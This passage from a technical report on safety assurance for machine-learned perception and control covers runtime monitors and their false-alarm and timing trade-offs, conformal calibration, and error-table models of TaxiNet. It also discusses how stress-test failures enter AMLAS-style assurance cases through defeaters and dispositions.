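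False alarms can also cause accidents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of safe runs, and the fallback causes an accident in 1 of every 1,000 runs with a false alarm. That adds 0.00005 to the failure probability in the first example, raising it from 0.000126 to about 0.000176.

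The rarer failures are, the more false alarms outnumber true ones. In 100,000 runs of the same system, 100 would fail and the monitor would detect 92 of them. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce almost 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 55 would be real. A person responding to these alarms may soon stop taking them seriously. The same false-alarm rate would be a minor problem with a robot that fails half the time, as many robots in published tests do.

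### Alarms that come too late

Suppose a fallback needs 2 seconds to prevent a collision, and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to process an image. The monitor must then detect the danger in an image recorded at least 2.1 seconds before the collision. The formula counts an alarm one second before the collision as a miss, although many tests would count it as a detection.

Liu and colleagues compared the timing of several monitors for robot arms, using a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. In one set of simulated household tasks, a monitor called FIPER detected about 51 of 75 failures, but its alarms came on average almost half a run after the failure began. Their own monitor, ReAP, detected about 61, on average 8% of a run before the failure began. This average covers only the detected failures, and some individual alarms may still have come too late.

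A monitor can easily raise early alarms if false alarms don't matter. With a different robot policy, a monitor called Diff-DAgger detected 59 of 60 failures, on average 12% of a run's length before they began. But judging from its published scores, it also raised false alarms in about 93% of successful runs.

How early an alarm must come depends on the failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. That may be enough for a robot that keeps repeating a useless movement, but not for one about to drop a plate. *ActProbe* (2026) instead looks for warning signs in the movements a policy plans, and reports alarms before the failure is visible.

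Running a monitor can also slow the system down. In the TaxiNet study, the monitor and fallback reduced processing speed from 33 to 25 images a second, which added about 10 milliseconds to each steering decision.

### Causes of failure that the model and monitor share

A monitor that misses 8% of dangerous situations in a broad test may miss a much larger share of the situations in which the model fails, because the same conditions may cause both to fail, which engineers call common-cause failure.

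*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. It lists hidden or invisible centreline markings as one possible cause of leaving the runway. If snow covers the markings, a monitor that uses the same camera loses the same information as the network.

The model and monitor can also have the same gap in their training data. Gupta and colleagues found that yellow lines on a test runway caused the taxiing network to fail. The monitor often missed these failures because none of its training runways had yellow lines.

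Shared hardware can also link a monitor to the system it checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply. In the real-robot tests of ReAP, the part that assesses the current scene ran on its own graphics processor, so it could raise an alarm without waiting for the policy. But it used the same three cameras as the policy, so a dirty lens would have affected both.

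Shared causes of failure limit how much a monitor can reduce risk. If 10% of the model's failures have a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting them, 10% of the original risk remains even if the monitor and fallback handle every other failure. A monitor that uses a different source of information can reduce this remaining risk. The TaxiNet monitor, for example, used the weather, the time of day and known skid marks instead of camera images. However, such a monitor has less information about the current scene and would not detect a new obstacle on the runway.

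### Testing on failure types the monitor has never met

If developers split their failures at random into training and test sets, both sets contain the same types of failure. The resulting detection rate says little about new types. A stricter test works as follows:

1. Group the failures by cause.
2. Withhold every example of one type, both from training and from the choice of alarm threshold.
3. Train the monitor on the other types and measure how many of the withheld failures it detects.
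4. Repeat the test for each type.

This gives developers evidence for figures like the 40% in the earlier example. The share of real failures that are of new types is harder to estimate. One simple method, Good–Turing estimation, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If 50 failures include five types seen only once, about 10% of future failures should be of new types. The 50 failures have to come from real operation or a random test, because a directed search finds some types far more often than they occur in operation.

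*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) reports results by type of failure. Its test set contains 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with equal numbers of each failure type within a task. Equal numbers make it easier to spot a type the monitor handles badly. But developers would have to weight each type's detection rate by how often that type occurs in operation to get an overall rate for the residual-risk formula.

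A runtime monitor can be less accurate on tasks withheld from its training. Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitor ReAP scored 0.770 when its training covered all ten simulated household tasks, but 0.677 on three tasks withheld from training. The five other monitors tested scored between 0.592 and 0.661 on the withheld tasks.

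Even this test was fairly easy, because the team set the alarm thresholds using successful runs of the withheld tasks, and failures in a new task may resemble those in a familiar one.

### Setting the alarm threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's alarm threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate *α*. A simple version has four steps:

1. Record *n* successful runs that played no part in training.
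2. Note the highest risk score in each run.
3. Sort these *n* scores and use the *k*-th lowest as the threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. During operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

The chance that a new successful run sets off any false alarm is then at most *α*. Suppose *n* is 99 and *α* is 5%, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the new run is like the 99 others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five.

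The method makes no assumption about how the monitor works, but with *n* runs it can't guarantee a rate below 1/(*n* + 1). *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its thresholds from 20 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. With 10 runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is about 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 runs.

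The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected. If they use 20 runs and set the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is at most about 5%. But about one such set in 20 produces a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 14%.

The central assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. New lighting, unfamiliar objects or a retrained policy can break this assumption. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) call calibration under such changes the open problem for monitors that work during a run. They note that monitors that use a policy's internal signals lose accuracy when the scene is cluttered, the lighting changes or someone rewords the instruction.

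Developers could instead get a guarantee about detection by reversing the method and using failed runs to set a threshold at which the monitor misses at most a chosen share of failures. But stress-test failures come from a search rather than normal operation, so the guarantee would cover only failures found by the same kind of search.

The guarantee must also cover the whole run and the complete monitor. When Liu and colleagues calibrated one part of ReAP separately for each moment, its alarms came earlier, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.618. ReAP raises an alarm if either of its two parts does, so if each part has a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, the combined rate is guaranteed only to be at most 2*α*. In one test with *α* set at 15%, the parts raised false alarms in 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and together they did so in 21 runs (28%). Each part slightly exceeded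 15%, which is possible because that rate is a target in the team's version of the method and is not formally guaranteed.

### How well current monitors perform

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of ReAP with other monitors on three tasks performed by a real two-armed robot. The table shows balanced accuracy on 40 test runs per task, averaged over five alarm settings, and the computing time per check. All times except that for ReAP's current-scene check include about 67 milliseconds for running the policy.

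| Monitor | What it uses | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Camera images and planned movements | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 10 ms for the current scene, 81 ms for the prediction |
| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal signals | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 | 67 ms |
| LogpZO | Differences from successful runs | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 77 ms |
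| FIPER | Unusual images and uncertain movements | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 | 225 ms |
| STAC | Disagreement between repeated plans | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 | 224 ms |

ReAP scored highest or tied for highest on each task, but some of the margins are tiny. The robot succeeded at stacking plates 75% of the time, so 40 test runs would contain about ten failures. With so few failures, a difference between 0.900 and 0.893 could easily be due to chance.

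In simulation, ReAP scored best in all four settings on a measure that also rewards early alarms, but it had the highest balanced accuracy in only one. The best choice of monitor therefore depends partly on how much time the fallback needs.

Developers of a monitor usually choose the tests and set up the competing methods, so independent comparisons are valuable. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

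Every specialist model that could be compared with its general-purpose original did worse than the original. Specialist training may have taught the models to recognise the failures in one collection of recordings at the expense of others. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touch. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and for a monitor, missing a failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

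The models in this test judged finished attempts, so the results don't directly apply to monitors like ReAP. Judging a finished attempt should be easier, if anything, because the whole recording is available.

Simulated results can also be too optimistic. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor perfectly separated failed from successful attempts on one set of simulated tasks. On a physical robot, the best monitor ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 84% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 64% to 100%.

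The physical tests had very few runs, so the researchers checked whether that explained the gap. They drew equally small samples from the simulated runs, and the monitors still did much better on those than on the physical robot. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of each failure was recorded. A person stopped the physical robot soon after things went wrong, so its recordings show only about two seconds of failure. A monitor that does well on complete recordings of failures may be relying on images recorded too late for a fallback to help.

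### The argument in ASTM F3269

A sufficiently reliable monitor and fallback might make up for a main system that nobody can fully verify. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), develops this argument for unmanned aircraft. Its design is a version of the Simplex architecture, and the standard's term for the unverified part is the "complex function".

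Engineers first define the limits within which the aircraft is safe, then set the monitor's alarm threshold so that the fallback has time to act before the aircraft crosses a limit. They develop the monitor, switch and fallback as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. If these parts work, the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the complex function does, so the complex function needs less evidence. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this idea to learned components, which may behave unexpectedly as long as the rest of the architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

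The argument holds only in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can handle it, which ASTM defines as the system's coverage. A stress test of the complete system can look for failures outside this coverage, such as a state in which the monitor raises an alarm but the fallback can no longer help.

The monitor also needs trustworthy data. Under the standard, neither the monitor nor the fallback may directly use data that lacks sufficient evidence of its quality. A separate component, the input manager, must first check such data, for example by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves.

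This requirement is manageable for a controller. If a neural network flies the aircraft, a monitor can check the altitude with conventional instruments. The requirement is much harder to meet for perception, because the network's output may be the only source of the information the monitor needs. A monitor that checks whether a car's planned path crosses any detected object will approve a path through a pedestrian the network failed to detect.

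Consistency checks catch only some of these errors. If TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's position jumps 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second, the input manager can reject it as physically impossible. But an estimate that is always 2 m too far to the left passes the check, because the aircraft's movements still look normal.

A second neural network that monitors the camera images doesn't solve the problem either, because it is as hard to verify as the first. A fallback that steers back to the centreline also needs perception to locate it, unlike one that only brakes in a straight line.

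An independent sensor can support the argument for a less demanding requirement. A satellite receiver accurate to 3 m is not accurate enough to check whether an aircraft is within 1.5 m of the centreline. On a wide runway, it may still detect that the aircraft is nearing the edge while there is time to stop. The developers could then use the monitor to argue that the aircraft will stay on the runway, but they would need other evidence that it meets the 1.5 m requirement.

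## How does evidence about a model become evidence about the whole system?

A model's error rate isn't enough to predict how often the system will have an accident, because some errors do far more harm than others, as in the pendulum and taxiing examples.

The probability of harm from model errors is a sum over all the states *s* that the system can be in:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P(s)\;P(\text{error}\mid s)\;P(\text{harm}\mid s,\text{error})$$

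The three factors are how often the state occurs, how often the model makes an error in it, and how often that error leads to harm. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck that its detector may miss (the figures here are invented):

| Distance to the truck | Share of images | Error rate | Chance that an error causes a crash | Crashes per 100 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 99% | 2% | 1 in 1 million | 2 |
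| Near | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Almost all the detector's errors happen at long range, but 98% of the crashes come from errors at short range. Halving the long-range errors would nearly halve the error rate but prevent only 1% of the crashes.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar calculation to estimate how often perception errors cause collisions. It counts an error only if it changes the planner's decision. Suppose the car needs a 60 m gap to the car in front, but the real gap is 50 m. The planner still brakes if the system estimates 55 m, but not if it estimates 65 m, so only the second error counts.

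They multiply the rate of such errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where the error would cause a collision. Using recorded traffic from German highways, they conclude that the error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average a million hours between collisions. For comparison, they put human drivers at one severe accident per 100,000 hours. The highway calculation covers only missed vehicles, because a false alarm on these roads would have to last more than a second to have serious consequences.

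Multiplying the two figures assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain can break this assumption, since it obscures the camera's view and lengthens the stopping distance. Suppose it rains heavily during 5% of driving. In dry weather, the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and 5% of situations are dangerous. In heavy rain, the error rate is 1 in 100 and 40% of situations are dangerous. Multiplying the two averages gives about 4 collisions per 100,000 situations, but calculating collisions separately for each kind of weather gives a total of about 20.

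Oboril and colleagues allow for this by doing the calculation separately for each road type and speed range, and developers could also separate it by weather. The result will still be too low if developers overlook a condition that makes both errors and danger more likely.

### Errors in consecutive images

Cars and aircraft process many images per second, so missing an object in one image seldom matters. Suppose a car brakes too late only if its detector misses an object in five consecutive images, and the detector misses it in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing it in all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%.

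The detector's error rate is 1% in both cases. At ten images per second, a run of five or more misses would begin about once every 32 years if the errors were independent, but about once every two and a half minutes with the 90% figure.

Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, they may be roughly independent, because the drops differ from image to image, but if the vehicle's surface reflects light in a misleading way, the same error will recur in every image.

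Many systems use a tracker, a program that remembers an object for a while after the detector loses it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 1% of images and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing 14 images in a row is still about 0.25%. The tracker is very effective against isolated misses but gives much less protection against long runs of them.

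Experiments with simulated perception errors also show that long gaps in detection are especially dangerous. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examines a car following another vehicle. Raising the share of images with a correct detection reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

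In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. The researchers caused these gaps deliberately, so the result shows how dangerous they are but not how often they occur.

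Testers should therefore keep test images in their original order and report how long each run of consecutive errors lasts, which can't be measured if the images are shuffled.

### Replacing the model with a table of its errors

One way to connect a model's errors to system failures is to measure the errors and put them into a simplified model of the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They defined failure as straying more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35° away from it.

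1. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three: left, straight and right.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it assigned each true range to each estimated range. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities. For example, the network classified 4,748 of 7,035 images with a straight heading correctly, which is 67.5%.
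4. They built a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. At each step, the chain draws an estimate using the measured probabilities, the controller goes straight or turns left or right, and the aircraft moves accordingly.
5. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the chance of a failure within a given number of steps. Unlike random simulation, this calculation accounts for every path through the chain.

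The probabilities for the heading were:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, but the network estimates that it is heading left. The controller steers right, which leaves the aircraft right of the centreline and heading right. If the network again estimates a left heading and places the aircraft on the centreline, the controller steers further right and the aircraft's heading exceeds 35°. According to the published probabilities, the aircraft has about a 1% chance of turning too far within its first two steering decisions.

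Mistaking a right heading for a straight one is more than three times as common as mistaking it for a left one. But after the more common mistake, the controller almost always goes straight or turns left, so that mistake hardly ever causes this failure.

The team then added a run-time guard, a set of rules that check neuron activity in the network. They had learned these rules from 5,554 other images by looking for activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten rejections in a row.

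The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, the network's accuracy for heading rose only from 70% to 76%, but it mistook a right heading for a left one in 4.8% of cases, down from 10.7%. This reduced the chance of turning too far within two decisions from about 1% to 0.4%. The system improved more than the network's accuracy did because the guard removed many of the most harmful errors.

The chain treats every new image as an independent draw, so it gives ten rejections in a row a probability of only about 3 in 100 million. But images taken moments apart look alike. If each rejection made the next 90% likely, the system would give up at about 7% of its steering decisions. Because it assumes independence, the chain also can't represent a long skid mark that misleads the network at every step.

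The measured probabilities are also uncertain. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the 3/*n* bound the error rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The team accounted for this uncertainty with a program called FACT, which calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability from the counts. PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could handle no more than four within the two-hour limit. Even then, the team had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, although including them made little difference in a smaller test.

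These intervals cover only chance variation in the sample of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images represent real operation and that conditions won't change. The ranges are also coarse, so an estimate wrong by a few centimetres can fall into the wrong range and count as an error. The team left for future work the task of checking the results against more realistic simulations.

### Testing the complete loop

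Developers can avoid these simplifications by testing the complete system in closed loop. To find out which component caused a failure, they replay the run and replace one component's output with the correct value. If the system now passes, that component's errors contributed to the failure. Fremont and colleagues did this with TaxiNet. When they gave its controller the aircraft's true position, every failed run passed.

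The same idea can identify the image feature that caused a network's error. In one failure that Chakraborty and Bansal found, the taxiing network seemed to mistake a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway when they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. When they inserted the daytime marking into a night image at different levels of brightness, the network's position error shrank as the marking got darker. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the marking caused the failure.

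Failures are harder to divide among components when several components contribute to the same failure. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian late and then brakes too gently. Correcting either problem might prevent the collision. If perfect perception would prevent 80 out of 100 collisions and better braking would prevent 50, at least 30 collisions are counted in both figures. In other cases, correcting one component won't help until developers also correct the other. Developers therefore need to test combinations of substitutions as well as single ones.

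The replay must also repeat the same random events, such as sensor noise. If a run would pass half the time without any substitution, a single pass after a substitution is weak evidence that the substitution caused it.

Closed-loop tests include interactions that an error table leaves out, but estimating a small failure probability with them takes a huge number of runs. Developers can use a few hundred closed-loop runs to check whether the error table correctly predicts the failure rate and the lengths of error series, then use the table to estimate the probability of rarer events.

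### Weighting test results by how the system is used

Both approaches depend on the operational profile, which is reliability engineers' term for how often the system receives each kind of input in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines this profile with tests of local robustness, which measure how often small changes to an input make a classifier give the wrong answer.

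They divide the possible inputs into small cells. If *Op*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, the overall error probability is:

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

They estimate *Op*ᵢ by placing a small, smooth bump at each recorded input and adding the bumps together. They estimate *λ*ᵢ by testing the classifier on random inputs from the cell. They also calculate the uncertainty of each estimate and use it to set an upper bound on *λ*.

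One example used two-dimensional data from a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use raised the figure to 0.49%. The classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid, so the method compresses each image into as few as eight numbers, estimates the operational profile in this smaller space and tests a random sample of regions.

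The method rests on seven assumptions, several of them doubtful in practice:

- **The data represent real use.** Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, however common each category is. Developers would then have to reweight the data.
- **All inputs in a cell have the same correct label.** The cells are smaller than the shortest distance between recorded examples with different labels. New data may contain examples that are closer together.
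- **The classifier is better than random guessing in every cell.** When a cell contains no recorded data, the method takes the classifier's most common answer as correct.
- **Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.** Real changes, such as a moving shadow, alter many pixels in a coordinated way.
- **The estimates for different cells are independent.** Dong and colleagues say this is hard to justify.

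The other two are that the existing data show how far apart the classes are and that, for images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions.

Taking the classifier's own answers as correct is especially risky in a region where a stress test would find failures. If the classifier is wrong for 95% of inputs in an empty cell, the method takes the wrong label as correct and calculates an error rate of 5%.

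This may help explain why the ordinary test error in the two-dimensional example was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. If the test points come from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability and should roughly agree. A small test set could also explain the difference.

The reported upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Putting the listed variance into the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The formula gives the published bound only if the listed figure is actually the standard deviation. An assessor should therefore recalculate such a bound before relying on it.

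### From hazards to model requirements, and back

An error probability also needs a limit to compare it with, and that limit depends on what the system does. For an underwater inspection vehicle, Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis called HAZOP, in which engineers ask what would happen if each piece of information passed between components were wrong, late or missing. For example, if the vehicle misclassifies a pipeline, it may navigate badly and come too close to it.

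Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to the hazard. If any one of several failures is enough to cause it, adding their probabilities gives an upper bound on the probability of the hazard. If several must happen together, engineers can multiply their probabilities only if the failures are independent. Engineers then work down the tree from an acceptable accident probability to find the highest failure probability they can allow for the classifier.

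Salay and colleagues extend this chain to single images. For each hazard, they work out which sequences of perception errors could cause a crash. They then multiply how often the situation occurs, how often such a sequence occurs in it, and how often the sequence leads to a crash. The results for all hazards, plus an allowance for hazards the analysis missed, must stay within a total risk budget.

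Suppose the hazard is turning left in front of an oncoming car, and the developers allow one crash from it per million trips (the figures are invented). If the dangerous situation occurs on one trip in ten, and the developers cautiously assume that every hazardous sequence ends in a crash, the detector may produce such a sequence in at most 1 in 100,000 of these turns.

Suppose the hazardous sequence is five misses in a row just before the turn, and the risk budget allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of it. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the oncoming car in 10% of images, because 0.1⁵ is 1 in 100,000. If each miss makes the next 90% likely, the detector can miss the car in only about 0.0015% of images. This requirement is more than 6,000 times stricter, although the hazard and the risk budget are the same.

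Developers can then use test results to calculate how high the system's crash rate could be. Suppose testers check one image from each of 30,000 separate turns of this kind and find no misses. The 3/*n* bound still allows a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With the 90% figure, that rate would mean about 6.6 crashes per million trips, over six times the budget. The developers would need about 200,000 such turns without a miss to support the claim. They could instead add a second sensor or make the car wait for a larger gap, which would change the requirement for the detector.

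Salay and colleagues calculate the margin of error with a normal approximation, so the margin is zero if the test finds no errors. The 3/*n* bound is safer in that case. They also recommend a separate test for each condition that affects perception, such as rain or low sun, because an average over all conditions can hide a high error rate in one of them.

### Sensors, timing, other software and people

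Salay and colleagues assume that all other components work as designed. If the camera sometimes fails, developers have to add its failure rate. They also need evidence about everything that happens between the model's output and the vehicle's movement.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA's Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) distinguish a trained model from the component that contains it, which also includes the hardware and the software that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. They call for evidence about the model, the component and the whole aircraft. They also distinguish the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft, because converting a model for a smaller processor can change its outputs. Tests of the original model don't cover errors introduced by the conversion.

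A correct output can still arrive too late. At 30 m/s, a delay of 0.15 seconds adds 4.5 m to a car's stopping distance. A simulator that waits for the network to finish processing each image before moving the car leaves out this delay. To include it, developers have to run the software on the real processor alongside the other programs, or add measured delays to the simulation.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists human interaction among the factors that make autonomous systems hard to assure. Simulators often represent people with simple rules. In the stress test of ACAS X, for example, every simulated pilot waited exactly five seconds and then complied perfectly. The test therefore provides no evidence about a pilot who responds after eight seconds or climbs when told to descend.

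People may also change their behaviour as the model improves. If a detector's errors become ten times rarer, the supervisor may pay less attention and correct a smaller share of them. In the formula at the start of the section, the probability of an error then falls, but the probability of harm after an error rises. If developers measure how well supervisors respond to an early version of the model, they can't assume that supervisors will respond as well to later versions.

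### Combining evidence about several components

Compositional assurance aims to derive claims about a system from evidence about its parts. A common tool is a contract, which states what a component guarantees and under which assumptions. A detector's contract might guarantee that it reports any car within 60 m in at most 0.3 seconds, assuming daylight and a clean lens. If the planner's contract assumes that the report arrives within 0.2 seconds, the two contracts are incompatible, even if both components pass their own tests.

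Contracts can also include probabilities. Suppose a trip is safe whenever five components all meet their guarantees, and each component fails to meet its guarantee on at most 1 in 10,000 trips. Then at most 5 in 10,000 trips are unsafe, even if the failures have a common cause. This figure doesn't include trips on which the contracts' assumptions don't hold, so those have to be added. The calculation also fails if the contracts omit an interaction that can cause harm even when every component meets its guarantee.

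Recent work tries to combine different kinds of evidence in one assurance case. For inspection robots, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) combines formal checks of the design and failure probabilities from PRISM with evidence from operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formalizes the safety argument for an automated parking system in order to calculate how much confidence to place in each claim and link it to evidence about the model and its operation. Such a calculation can still overstate confidence if it treats two pieces of evidence as independent when both came from the same simulator.

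According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a general framework for combining such evidence was still a research objective in October 2026. The framework would have to specify what each piece of evidence means, which assumptions must hold for it to remain valid, and how to combine a proof about one component with test results for another.

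## How does stress-test evidence enter a certification argument?

A failure found by a stress test enters an assurance case as a reason to doubt that the system is safe. The developers have to answer it with evidence, for example that they have fixed the cause or that the system will never meet the conditions that caused the failure in use. An assessor can count this answer, together with a record of which conditions the stress test searched, in the system's favour.

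### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway while taxiing". Developers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. The argument gives the reasons why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. It also rests on assumptions, for example that the aircraft taxis only by day.

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development process together with a verifiable statement of fact. By this definition, a folder of simulation recordings becomes evidence only when the developers add a statement such as "TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs on this runway". An assessor can check that statement and see that it covers only one runway.

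Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such a case for a learned component. It has six stages. At the end of each, the developers fill in a template for one part of the argument. Stress tests can contribute to all of them:

| Stage | What the developers have to justify | What stress tests can contribute |
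|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements given to the learned component | Dangerous situations that the hazard analysis missed |
| 2. Requirements | The translation of those requirements into measurable ones for the model | The errors that lead to system failures |
| 3. Data | The relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data | Conditions missing from the training data |
| 4. Learning | The choice and training of the model | Failures to retrain on |
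| 5. Verification | The claim that the model meets each requirement | Results of an independent search |
| 6. Deployment | The claim that the component stays safe inside the system | Closed-loop failures, and errors the system has to tolerate |

Stage 5 sets the strictest conditions. The verification must be independent of the model's development, and the test data must cover the operating environment and exclude anything used in training. The developers also need evidence that the test platform represents the real one. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop this last claim, although it is often the hardest to support for a stress test in a simulator.

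The TaxiNet study met the independence condition only in its first round of tests, when Fremont and colleagues did not know which images Boeing had used for training. They then learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, with similar results. After that, they retrained the network and tested the retrained versions themselves. This is normal in research, but an assessor would want someone else to run the final test.

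In stage 6, the developers keep a log of the errors they expect from the model, based on earlier tests, so that they can design the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, a tracker can bridge the gap when a car's detector briefly loses a pedestrian behind an obstacle. A failure that remains after retraining belongs in this log.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and the assurance case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. A model can pass every test in stage 5 and still be unsafe because someone chose the wrong requirement in stage 1.

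### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of an assurance case. It may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that a piece of evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is reliable. For TaxiNet, one defeater of each type would be:

- The aircraft leaves the runway at a crossing, so the claim that it stays on the runway is false.
- The simulator may draw shadows wrongly, so its afternoon results are unreliable.
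- All the runs were on one runway, so even reliable results don't support a claim about other runways.

Developers can't resolve a defeater by adding successes under other conditions. Ten thousand good runs on open runway don't reduce the doubt about the crossing. If the claim allows a small failure probability, the defeater stays open until the developers find out how common the failing conditions are.

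A failure found in a stress test first has to be checked for validity. Dismissing it as a simulator fault also takes evidence, such as a replay of the same conditions on a test track. Otherwise, any unwelcome result could be blamed on an unrealistic simulator.

They also have to decide how far the doubt extends. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes failure as a chain: a triggering condition in the input exposes a weakness in the model, the model makes an error, and the error becomes a safety failure if nothing downstream compensates for it. At the crossing, the triggering condition is other pavement hiding the runway's markings. The weakness is probably that the network can't estimate its position without markings. If so, snow or worn paint could expose the same weakness on any part of any runway, and a fix that works only at this crossing would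 leave most of the doubt unresolved.

### Four ways to dispose of a failure

Once developers have confirmed a failure and understood its cause, they can correct it, exclude the conditions in which it occurs from the operating domain, guard against it, or accept it. Each choice requires different evidence.

| Disposition | What changes | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model or another component | The cause, fresh tests under the failing conditions, and tests for regressions elsewhere |
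| Exclude | The operating domain | The boundary of the failing conditions, and a reliable way to keep the system outside them |
| Guard | The system gains a monitor and a fallback | How often the monitor detects the failure in time, and how often the fallback then prevents it |
| Accept | Nothing | How often the failure will cause harm, and why that is tolerable |

There is good evidence that retraining corrected TaxiNet's shadow problem on the simulated runway. Fremont and colleagues had confirmed the cause, and the retrained network performed consistently at all hours and under each type of cloud.

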